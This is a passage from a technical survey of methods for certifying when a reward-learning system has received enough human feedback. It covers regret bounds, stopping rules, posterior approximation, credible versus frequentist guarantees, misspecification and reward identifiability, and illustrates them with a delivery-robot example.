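Brown and Niekum compared a bound on the 95% value-at-risk with the bound from Syed and Schapire's formula on 200 random nine-by-nine grids, using Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to produce the policy. After one demonstration, the value-at-risk bound averaged 0.94 and Syed and Schapire's bound was 142.59. No policy in these grids can have a regret above 10, since rewards within a grid differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Syed and Schapire's bound was therefore uninformative, even after nine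 demonstrations, when it was 47.53. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The value-at-risk bound was at or above the true regret in 98% of cases, and Syed and Schapire's bound was in all of them.

A driving simulation shows what goes wrong when a bound relies on feature totals alone. Brown and Niekum gave the learner one 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything. They then bounded the regret of three ready-made policies.

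| Policy | Collisions | 95% value-at-risk bound | Worst-case bound from feature totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps right, avoids cars | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies correctly. The bound from feature totals put the safe policy last, because that policy kept right while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, and a car spends far more time in a lane than in a collision.

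The older guarantees do have the advantage of needing neither a prior nor a value for β. The sampling method needs so few demonstrations because it assumes a particular link between what people want and what they do.

### Tests in four simulated worlds

Trinh and colleagues first checked the bound in five-by-five grids with four features. At confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, the bound was at or above the true nEVD in almost every grid. It fell close to zero within five or six demonstrations.

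They then tested the stopping rule in four worlds. Two of them, a gridworld with a goal and a looping road with traffic, have a finite number of states. The other two are continuous. Lunar Lander is a standard spacecraft-landing task, and in Lavaworld a robot must reach a goal smoothly without touching a pit of lava. The simulated demonstrator picked a state at random and gave the best action there or, in the continuous worlds, the best trajectory from there.

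The rule required 95% confidence that the nEVD was below 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. One baseline was the convergence rule. The other set aside every i-th demonstration and stopped once the policy agreed with all those it had set aside. Trinh and colleagues tried five settings of each baseline and kept the two with the best trade-off between accuracy, measured by the F1 score, and number of demonstrations. This selection gave the baselines some help.

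| Compared with the regret rule | F1 score | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence, finite worlds | Lower | Fewer (median difference of 12%) |
| Convergence, continuous worlds | Lower | More |
| Held-out check, finite worlds | No significant difference | More |
| Held-out check, continuous worlds | No significant difference | More |

In the finite worlds, the regret rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold and used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out check. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that it would be more accurate than both baselines, and they describe this prediction as partly supported. The p-value for the comparison with the held-out check was close to 1, so there is no evidence that the regret rule is more accurate than that baseline.

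The held-out check needs many demonstrations because the robot cannot learn from the ones set aside for testing, and because its actions must match the demonstrated ones exactly. A robot fails if it chooses a different action that is just as good.

The variant that requires a percentage improvement over a known policy needs a lower bound, so it uses the bottom 5% of the sampled improvements instead of the top 5% of the sampled regrets. In the finite worlds, its F1 score fell from 1.00 when the required improvement was 20% to 0.95 when it was 60%. In the continuous worlds, it stayed at 0.99. In most of the errors behind the decline, the robot kept asking although its policy was already good enough. This variant needed about six trajectories in the continuous worlds, but demonstrations in 67% of all states in the finite ones. The nEVD rule needed similar amounts. Having to demonstrate two thirds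 of all states saves a person little work, though the simulated demonstrator chose its states at random.

The robot can need fewer demonstrations if it chooses the states itself. Trinh and colleagues borrowed a rule for this from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Brown, Cui and Niekum. For each state, the robot computes the value-at-risk of its regret when it starts there, then requests a demonstration from the state where this is highest. A delivery robot unsure about lawns would ask about a street with a lawn. In the two finite worlds, this gave a modest reduction of about 13% in the share of states needed for both versions of the rule, with no loss of accuracy. Trinh and colleagues left continuous worlds, where the robot can't check every state, to future work.

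They also replaced some demonstrations with suboptimal ones. Accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal. False declarations of sufficiency, the more dangerous error, rose faster and reached 5% when around 20% were suboptimal. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend, so it did not become more cautious as its evidence got worse.

### A study with eleven people

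Trinh and colleagues then recruited 11 people on a university campus. Each taught a simulated agent six times, once for every combination of two worlds and three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was in use. In the gridworld, participants taught a reward function they were shown. In the driving world, they wrote their own by assigning a weight to each of three lanes, to collisions and to dirt patches. Participants gave one action at a time until the agent signaled that it had enough, then rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched what they intended. The regret rule used 95% confidence and a threshold of 0.3.

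| | Regret rule | Convergence | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states shown | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states shown | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either baseline in both worlds. Its average ratings were the highest, but the differences were not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. Trinh and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the scale differently. With 11 people, the study could also have missed a real difference. Ratings are also an indirect measure, because participants may not notice a policy's mistakes. The researchers had the weights that each person was trying to teach, so they could have tested the certificate more directly by computing true regret.

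People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrator at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues think this is because people picked informative situations instead of random ones. In the gridworld, 14% of people's demonstrations were suboptimal, compared with 8% in the driving world, where they followed reward functions they had written themselves. Both rates are below the level at which false declarations became common in simulation.

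### What the method assumes and what it costs

Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot has the same features as the demonstrator, can correctly translate the demonstrated states and actions into its own, and can find a good policy for any given reward function. They call these assumptions strong but common in human–robot interaction research, and point to progress on all three. The calculation also depends on the Boltzmann model with a chosen β, on the demonstrated actions being independent given the reward, and on a prior, which was uniform in their experiments. They suggest estimating the demonstrator's reliability in a calibration stage before teaching starts.

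In the simulations, most of these assumptions were true by construction, because the researchers drew the true reward function from the family the learner was considering. The simulated demonstrator was, if anything, more reliable than the Boltzmann model assumes. The results show that the calculation works when its inputs are correct.

The main practical drawback is computing time. To find the probability of a demonstrated action under a proposed reward function, the learner needs the Q-values for that reward function, so it has to solve the decision process again at every step of the random walk. With Brown and Niekum's settings, it does this 10,000 times per check. Starting each solution from the previous one helps, but the learner has to repeat the whole check after every new demonstration.

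Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) timed a sampling method of this sort on small grids in *MAVRL*, and each run took about 155 seconds. At that speed, a robot that reran the method after each of 15 demonstrations would need almost 40 minutes. The paper describes this kind of sampling as intractable on continuous control tasks.

### Faster ways to compute the posterior

MAVRL replaces the random walk with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. A neural network takes in a state and an action and puts out a mean and a variance for the reward there. Training adjusts this distribution, q, to maximise

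Σ E[log P(Dₘ | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R))

The sum is over the kinds of feedback m, and the average is over reward functions drawn from q. The first term is higher when q explains the feedback better, and the KL divergence penalizes q's distance from the prior. In practice, training multiplies this penalty by a weight and adds a term that keeps the rewards consistent with a second network. This network estimates Q-values so that the learner doesn't have to solve the decision process repeatedly.

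The method accepts any feedback for which someone can write down a human model, and Baur and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Their model of stops differs from Jeon and colleagues', which compares the robot's plan with standing still. In MAVRL, the chance that the person stops the robot at a given step is

1 − exp(−λ × accumulated regret)

where older mistakes count for less and a larger λ means a less patient person.

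MAVRL took under 5 seconds on the grids, about a thirtieth of the time sampling took, and about 47 seconds on Lunar Lander. The resulting policies were at least as good as those from sampling. Combining all four kinds of feedback also helped. On a grid with a cliff, comparisons alone scored 59, demonstrations 80, ratings 41 and stops 84, while all four together scored 100, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an optimal one. But the combination had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount, a single informative kind often did better than the combination on the grids. All of the feedback was simulated.

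MAVRL has no regret bound or stopping rule. A learner could add one by drawing reward functions from q and continuing from step 2, but the bound would only be as good as q. MAVRL extends AVRIL, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) found to be badly overconfident. On 100 random grids, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. The paper attributes this to the Q-value network, which gives a single estimate and so ties the rewards to one policy. It did not test MAVRL, but MAVRL has the same kind of network.

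MAVRL also draws the error in each state's reward independently, which matters because regret depends on sums of rewards. Suppose a route crosses 100 cells of lawn, and the robot's uncertainty about the penalty for each cell has a standard deviation of 1. If all the cells share one unknown penalty, the total has a standard deviation of 100. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only 10. A certificate that treated shared errors as independent could therefore greatly understate the robot's uncertainty about its regret.

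Bajgar and colleagues' own method, QVIRL, avoids both problems by fitting a joint distribution over the optimal Q-values, including the correlations between them. It then gets the rewards in one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. Calculating rewards from Q-values takes little computation, but calculating Q-values from rewards requires solving the decision process. On the same 100 grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for a slow reference method based on sampling. QVIRL also learned the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from screen pixels, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. Its scores were close to those of a leading method that produces no posterior.

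QVIRL is less accurate about unlikely reward functions, which a bound on the 95% value-at-risk depends on. Bajgar and colleagues used each method's posterior to choose a policy that would do well in the worst 10% of cases, then scored the policies against the reference posterior. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an optimal one, QVIRL's policy averaged 50 in those cases and the slow method's averaged 62.

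## What the certified probability means

The 95% in a certificate at 95% confidence is an average chance of a good policy over the people the learner might be working for, weighted by its prior. A particular person's chance can be lower, even if the learner computes its posterior exactly.

Suppose the delivery robot's designers give R2 a prior probability of 0.96 because they think almost everyone cares about lawns. The robot then passes the 95% test before it has received any feedback, and takes the long route. If the designers are right, 96% of customers get the route they want, but the certificate is still wrong for every customer whose reward function is R1.

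### Credible and frequentist guarantees

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee credible. If people's reward functions occur as often as the prior assumes, and people choose as the human model predicts, at least 95% of the certificates will be true. Under a frequentist guarantee, the robot must have at most a 5% chance of issuing a false certificate whatever the person's reward function is, and that chance comes only from the noise in the person's answers. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which needed over a million demonstrations, is frequentist.

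The difference depends on the prior. Suppose β is 0.5 and the robot keeps asking the person to choose between the two routes until R1 or R2 reaches a posterior probability of 95%.

| Prior on R2 | False certificates for people with R1 | False certificates for people with R2 | Average, weighted by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 22.3% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.96 | 100% | 0% | 4.0% |

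Every average is below 5%, as the credible guarantee requires. With even odds, the robot stops when one route is ahead by two choices, so the error rate is the same for both kinds of person. With a prior of 0.9, it stops when the long route is ahead by one choice or the short route is ahead by four, so someone with R1 who picks the long route by mistake on the first question immediately gets a false certificate.

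A prior that looks neutral can still favour one answer. Suppose the designers treat every penalty between 0 and 30 minutes per unit of lawn as equally likely. The long route is best whenever the penalty is at least 1.5 minutes, which covers 95% of that range. This robot would also certify the long route before receiving any feedback.

### Checking after every answer

A learner that tests for sufficiency after each answer stops the first time the test passes. This doesn't affect a credible guarantee, because the decision to stop depends on the person's reward function only through the answers, which the posterior already takes into account. The same is true when the learner uses earlier answers to choose its next question.

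A frequentist guarantee calculated for a fixed number of answers does not hold if the learner checks repeatedly. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate for one check has a false-alarm rate of about 19% over ten equally spaced checks, and a false alarm is certain if the checks continue forever.

In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) measured how a credible stopping rule performs when its prior is wrong. Their program helps someone choose the best of 11 or 15 alternatives by asking how many times better one is than another. After each answer, it updates its ranking and usually asks about the leader and a close rival. For every rival, it calculates the posterior probability that choosing the leader instead would lose more than 5%. It stops when these probabilities add up to 10% or less, or when it reaches a limit on questions.

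The noise level in the person's answers is unknown, so the program needs a prior for it. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend centring this prior on a scale of 0.6. With that setting, they ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of noise level and number of alternatives. The table shows how often the loss exceeded 5% in the runs that the rule stopped.

| True noise in the answers | 11 alternatives | 15 alternatives |
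|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.5% |

All of these rates are below the nominal 10%, although the 95% interval for the highest one runs from 6.6% to 13.5%. When they changed the prior scale to 0.3 and kept the true noise at 0.5, the rate rose to between 17.1% and 17.7%. The program stopped too early because its prior implied more reliable answers than the simulated users gave, which is also why the delivery robot stops too early when β is too high. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek describe their bound as "not a model-free frequency guarantee". Apart from the noise level, the simulated users also followed the assumed error model, so real people could produce larger errors.

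### A bound that holds at every check

A Bayesian learner can get a frequentist guarantee that holds however often it checks, if it is slower to dismiss unlikely hypotheses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior probability.

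The posterior probability of the truth has at most a δ chance of ever falling to δ times its starting value. One way to see this is to imagine a stock whose price is 1 divided by that probability. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, someone could make money on average by buying the stock and selling it at that level. That is impossible, because the price never rises on average.

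With δ = 0.05, the delivery robot should not rule out R1 until its posterior falls below 5% of its prior. If R1 starts at 0.04, the limit is 0.002. Two choices of the long route bring its posterior to 0.0021 and a third brings it to 0.0005, so the robot needs three to rule out R1. It also needs three if it starts with even odds. However long the questioning lasts, someone with R1 has only a 1.1% chance of ever choosing the long route three more times than the short one. The robot is therefore unlikely to rule out R1 wrongly, even though its designers thought people with R1 were rare.

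Bengio and colleagues use the result to decide when an AI system's proposed action is too dangerous. The system considers many theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. If the system averaged these probabilities, wrong theories could outweigh the right one, so it takes the highest probability among the theories that are still plausible. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at every check with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays in the set, the true probability of harm is no higher than the system's estimate. A reward learner could use the same method by counting regret above ε as harm.

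To set α, the designers need to know the prior probability they gave to the true hypothesis, even though they don't know which hypothesis is true. In the paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and an option exploded if its reward exceeded a limit. The prior gave equal probability to 1,024 sets of reward weights, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the posterior.

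For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that holds once there is enough data. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a learner can't tell when the bound applies.

All of these results require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. This is a form of realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Continuous weights with a smooth prior do not meet this requirement, because any exact set of weights has prior probability zero. The bound then guarantees only that the posterior probability of the truth is at least zero.

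### A confidence region for continuous weights

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a frequentist guarantee for continuous weights that needs no prior. They assume that the learner knows the feature map, that the reward is linear, and that people answer comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The learner takes the weights ŵ that make the n answers most likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights w* satisfy

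√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ(S + λI)(ŵ − w*)) ≤ C·√((k + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

Here k is the number of features, B is a limit on the length of the weight vector and C is a constant. The matrix S describes the questions. If xᵢ is the difference between the features of the two options in question i, then

S = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the region finite. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around ŵ that is narrow in the directions the questions tested and wide in the others. If the delivery robot asks only about its original two routes, every xᵢ is (3, −2) or its negative. The answers then tightly constrain 3w₁ − 2w₂, the difference in value between those routes, but otherwise barely constrain the weights.

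The learner can compute this region without knowing w*. It gets S from the questions and ŵ from the answers, and its designers supply the limits on the weights and features. It also needs a number for C, which the theorem does not specify.

If we ignore the λ term, the learner needs four times as many answers to halve the width of the ellipsoid. At 95% confidence, going from 2 features to 20 multiplies the number of answers by 4.6. With 20 features, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 17% more answers.

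The quantity γ can matter far more than either:

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB))

L is a limit on the length of any option's feature vector, so LB is the highest value an option can have. When one option is much better than the other, nearly everyone chooses it, and the answers give little information about how much better it is. The guarantee has to allow for this, so raising LB from 3 to 6 multiplies the required number of answers by more than 300.

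The learner can turn the region into a sufficiency certificate by finding its policy's largest regret over all weights in the ellipsoid and stopping if this is at most ε. This is the minimax regret rule, except that noisy answers can now rule out weights at a stated confidence level.

The guarantee covers a single check, on questions chosen without looking at the answers. A learner that checks repeatedly can divide its allowance for error, δ, by using δ/(t(t + 1)) at check t, since these amounts add up to δ over all checks. With 20 features and δ = 0.05, the hundredth check then needs about 40% more answers than a single check. If the learner chooses questions in response to earlier answers, the guarantee requires a different proof.

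Zhu and colleagues also use the region to choose a policy. Their pessimistic method picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over the weights in the region. They construct a four-action problem in which the policy that is best for ŵ has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner has seen. The pessimistic policy avoids actions that look good only because the data contain little evidence about them, and its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The learner can't use their bound on this regret as its certificate, because the bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which the learner doesn't know. It can still compute the largest regret over the ellipsoid.

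For a chatbot, φ usually comes from a language model with its last layer removed. Developers may keep training that model on the comparisons, but the proof requires φ to stay fixed.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

A learner can also certify its answers one at a time and ask for help when it can't certify one. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) call this KWIK learning in *Knows What It Knows*. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or output "I don't know" and then see the answer, possibly with noise. The chance of even one wrong answer must be at most δ, and the learner can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones.

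Their main example is a robot that looks for the cheapest of three routes. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The robot first takes the middle route and finds that stretches with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. An ordinary learner might fit the weights (1, 1, 1), estimate that the other two routes cost more, and keep taking the middle one forever, although the top route is cheaper.

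A KWIK learner works out which costs its data determine. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, because its features are the difference between two feature vectors the robot has seen. No combination of those two gives (0, 0, 1), so the robot can't work out the cost of a stretch with those features and tries the top route. It can then calculate the cost of every road. With k features and exact costs, it takes a wrong route at most k times.

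The limit is much higher when the observations are noisy, at roughly k³/ε⁴ for linear functions. The standard KWIK method needs 185 answers even to estimate a single probability, such as how often someone would pick the long route, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The Bayesian robot needed two because it assumed that the probability was either 82% or 18%.

Refusing to guess can also leave many questions unanswered. Suppose the correct answer is yes only when certain on-or-off conditions all hold, and the learner must find out which of 40 conditions matter. A learner that can guess makes at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK learner, which can't guess, may have to answer "I don't know" about a million times.

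*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a similar learner, which trains on random examples and may decline to classify some inputs. The method keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples and answers only when they all agree. Suppose a perfectly reliable person has chosen the long route, so the penalty for a unit of lawn is at least 1.5 minutes. If crossing one unit of lawn on another street would save 1 minute, every remaining hypothesis favours going round, but if it would save 2 minutes, the hypotheses disagree and the robot should ask.

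This method never makes a mistake if the examples contain no errors and the true rule is among the hypotheses. With finitely many hypotheses, the share of inputs it declines falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. With infinitely many, there is no general limit on that share. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for linear classifiers, some input distributions force any error-free learner to decline everything, but they obtain a limit when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians.

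Both frameworks need realizability, the assumption that the truth is in the hypothesis class, for their guarantees of accuracy. When all the remaining hypotheses agree, their shared answer is guaranteed to be right only if one of them is true. Li and colleagues require the limit on "I don't know" responses to hold even when realizability fails, so a learner could stop asking on schedule and give wrong answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* drops the assumption and shows that a learner that may decline to answer can match the best hypothesis in its class, though that hypothesis may still be poor.

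### Certifying every input or the average input

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) compares six ways for a learner to decide when it no longer needs its teacher. Each input had 8, 12 or 16 on-or-off features, and the correct answer depended on whether an odd or even number of features in a hidden subset were on. The teacher never made a mistake, and the learner aimed for an error rate of at most 2%.

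The table gives results for 600 tasks in which 90% of the inputs came from a restricted subset and 10% from the full range. The number of features, d, averaged 12.

| Stopping rule | Stopped | Stopped with an error rate above 2% | Average answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| After d random questions | 100% | 65% | 12 |
| After 2d random questions | 100% | 34% | 24 |
| When predictions stop changing | 99.8% | 32% | 27 |
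| When a test on fresh questions finds no errors | 88% | 0% | 1,033 |
| When random questions have covered every feature direction | 76% | 0% | 29 |
| After asking a known basis of questions | 100% | 0% | 12 |

A basis is a set of questions whose answers determine the answers to all other questions. Here, the learner can ask about d inputs that each have a single feature on. From the answers, it learns exactly which features the rule uses, so it can certify its answer to every possible input.

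The test on fresh questions certifies only the average error rate. A rule that is wrong on 2% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of answering 252 random questions without an error. Lu allowed up to eight tests, so the total chance of a false pass stays below 5%. A single test would have needed only 149 questions, so allowing for repeated tests increases the number of questions in each by about 70%.

When only 1% of inputs came from the full range, the learner could stop in 91% of tasks using the test on fresh questions, with an average error rate of 0.3%. It could stop in only 5% if it had to wait for random questions to cover every direction, because some directions rarely came up before it ran out of questions. Many of the learners that passed the test would therefore still be wrong on some rare inputs. Such errors may be acceptable in a film recommender, but the test is a poor basis for certifying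 a robot that occasionally encounters staircases.

The basis method needs far fewer answers because its designers have already specified how all inputs relate to one another. Lu proves that no algorithm can compute such a basis for every possible feature map from the map's code. For an ordinary list of features, a basis is usually easy to find by hand.

### The least interaction that can suffice

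The basis method also uses the fewest questions possible in the worst case, because there are 2ᵈ possible rules and fewer than d yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish them all. A learner that stops sooner must rely on assumptions that favour some rules over others.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds for groups. N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives until their expected scores for each objective are within ε of one another with high probability. They may start with different priors. In the worst case, whatever method they use and however much computing power they have, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

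M·N²·log(1/ε)

For one person, one robot and one objective, this is hardly an obstacle. Ten agents instead of two would raise the bound 25-fold.

Nayebi gets a stronger bound for methods in which the agents first arrive at a common prior and no bit of a message is too decisive:

M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε))

D is the number of possible states in the smallest task, and ν measures how far apart the priors are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the term D·ν is 100,000. Nayebi concludes that people will need to agree on a small list of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode every value. That is sensible advice, but these are worst-case bounds, and an ordinary task may need much less communication. Agents that have exchanged enough bits to agree could also still share a mistaken view of what someone wants.

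### When none of the hypotheses is true

Suppose the person finds crossing a unit of lawn as bad as 1.9 minutes of travel, but the robot still considers only R1 and R2, with penalties of 0 and 3 minutes per unit. For this person, the short route scores −5.8 and the long one −5. With β = 0.5, they pick the long route about 60% of the time. If 60 out of 100 answers favour the long route, the robot puts the odds at about ten trillion to one in favour of R2.

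R2 is false, and it predicts that the person would pick the long route 82% of the time. But R1 predicts 18%, which is even further from the truth, and the posterior only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it favors R2. This does no harm on the original street, where the long route is better. But suppose that on another street the long route takes 7 minutes, while the short one still takes 2 minutes and crosses 2 units of lawn. Under R2 the long route is better by 1 minute, but for this person it is worse by 1.2 minutes. If the tolerated regret is 1 minute, the robot's certificate is false despite a confidence level of almost 100%. More answers to the original question would raise that confidence further.

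Bayesian learning normally behaves this way under misspecification, which is when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth does. In the delivery job, it is 0.13 per answer for R2 and 0.43 for R1. Each answer adds the difference, 0.30 on average, to the logarithm of the odds on R2.

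The posterior may not settle at all if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gives an example in which it never converges. Something similar happens to the delivery robot if the person thinks a unit of lawn is exactly as bad as 1.5 minutes, because they then have no preference between the two routes and choose at random. If the robot keeps asking, its posterior swings forever between near-certainty about R1 and near-certainty about R2. If it stops at 95%, it certifies one of these two false reward functions at random, after an average of four answers. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) examines convergence failures in linear models and proposes a repair.

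Misspecification also changes what Bengio and colleagues' results can guarantee. They note that if the observations are independent, the posterior of a misspecified model moves to the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm. One of the paper's open problems is to find bounds that don't need one complete and correct theory.

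Designers can reduce the risk by including more hypotheses. If the robot considered every lawn penalty between 0 and 10 minutes, it would infer a value near 1.9 from the same 100 answers and be much less sure about the second street. This works because the wider range includes the true penalty. More hypotheses about the lawn penalty wouldn't help if the person were avoiding the short route because of a dog and the robot had no feature for dogs.

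## What more feedback cannot reveal

Suppose the delivery robot has the right features and the right human model, but works on a street where no route crosses a lawn. One route takes 2 minutes and the other takes 5. R1 and R2 both score these routes −2 and −5, so with β = 0.5, a person with either reward function picks the faster route 82% of the time. Each answer therefore leaves the odds between R1 and R2 unchanged, and they are still even after a thousand answers.

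The robot's certificate for this street is still correct. The faster route is best under both reward functions, so the robot has zero regret and could have stopped before asking anything. But the certificate doesn't cover streets with lawns. To get one that does, the designers have to measure regret on those streets too. The robot then fails the 95% test, and will keep failing it as long as it asks questions only on this street.

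It fails because the designers gave it even prior odds. With a prior of 96% on R2, it would also have passed for streets with lawns, because feedback that doesn't distinguish between two reward functions leaves their prior odds unchanged.

### Changes to the reward that leave the feedback unchanged

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of feedback if an unlimited amount of that feedback would single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions each common kind of feedback cannot distinguish. It represents a kind of feedback as a function f, where f(R) is everything a person with reward function R would reveal through unlimited feedback of that kind. If f(R) = f(R′), no amount of that feedback can distinguish R from R′. The paper's reward functions can depend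 on the current state, the action and the next state.

The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Someone who never errs gives the same answers before and after. A Boltzmann person doesn't. If β is 0.5 and they pick the long route 82% of the time, its value must be 3 higher, because a gap of 6 would raise the figure to 95%. In the limit, noisy answers therefore reveal more than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. (It also requires a known β, since the choices only reveal β multiplied by the gap.)

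Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is 4 in the park and 0 everywhere else. The robot then gains 4 points when it enters the park and loses them when it leaves, so a route through the park scores the same as before. In general, the values of Φ along a route cancel except for the one at the starting state, which all routes from there share.

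A third change is possible when an action has chance outcomes. If a footpath is dry half the time and flooded half the time, and a person's reward is −1 for a dry crossing and −5 for a flooded one, the average reward is −3. Swapping the two rewards gives the same average, so the person would make the same choice about whether to take the path. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state.

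Finally, the rewards for anything that can't happen in the environment are free to take any value.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who never errs | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states they visit |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann person | Potential shaping, redistribution, rewards that are out of reach |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, rewards that are out of reach |
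| Boltzmann comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | Positive scaling, everything that Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories leave open, and possibly more |

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues show that this is usually true in a fixed environment. Scaling, shaping or redistributing the reward leaves the best actions unchanged, and rewards the robot can't reach don't affect what it should do. With unlimited data, most kinds of feedback therefore contain enough information to find an optimal policy for the environment they came from.

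Error-free comparisons are the exception. Suppose someone prefers a delivery in 2 minutes to one in 5, and one in 5 to one in 10. A robot must choose between a route that always takes 5 minutes and one that takes 2 or 10 with equal probability. If the person dislikes every minute equally, the certain route is better, because the other averages 6. If they mostly care about getting the parcel within 3 minutes, the uncertain route is better. Both people rank the three outcomes in the same order, so they would answer every comparison identically. If the designers assumed a reward function that is linear in minutes, the robot could choose a route, but its choice would rest on that assumption rather than on the feedback.

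### Taking the reward to a new environment

Harmless ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. If the footpath floods 90% of the time in winter, crossing it is worth −4.6 on average under the person's true rewards and −1.4 under the swapped ones. When the way round is worth −4, the robot should go round under the true rewards but take the footpath under the swapped ones. It can't learn which to do from summer demonstrations.

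Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. Wherever the probabilities of the next states differ between the old environment and the new one, you can choose any expected value in the new environment and find a reward function that has that value and fits all the old demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the reward depends on the next state. It doesn't apply to comparisons of trajectories, because a person comparing particular outcomes would reveal a preference for the dry crossing.

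Assuming a linear reward function with known features rules out some rewards, but different weights can still fit the same answers. On the original street with a lawn, unlimited answers with a known β reveal only 3w₁ − 2w₂, the difference in value between the two routes. This difference is 3 for R2, with weights (−1, −3), and also for the weights (−3, −6), which describe someone who minds both minutes and lawns more and considers a unit of lawn as bad as 2 minutes rather than 3.

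| Weights | Long route's advantage when it takes 5 minutes | Long route's advantage when it takes 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | 3 | 1 |
| (−3, −6) | 3 | −3 |

The two people answer every question about the first street the same way but want different routes on the second street. Fixing the weight on minutes at −1 would exclude the second person. But when β is known, fixing that weight is an assumption about how strongly people mind a minute, not just a choice of unit.

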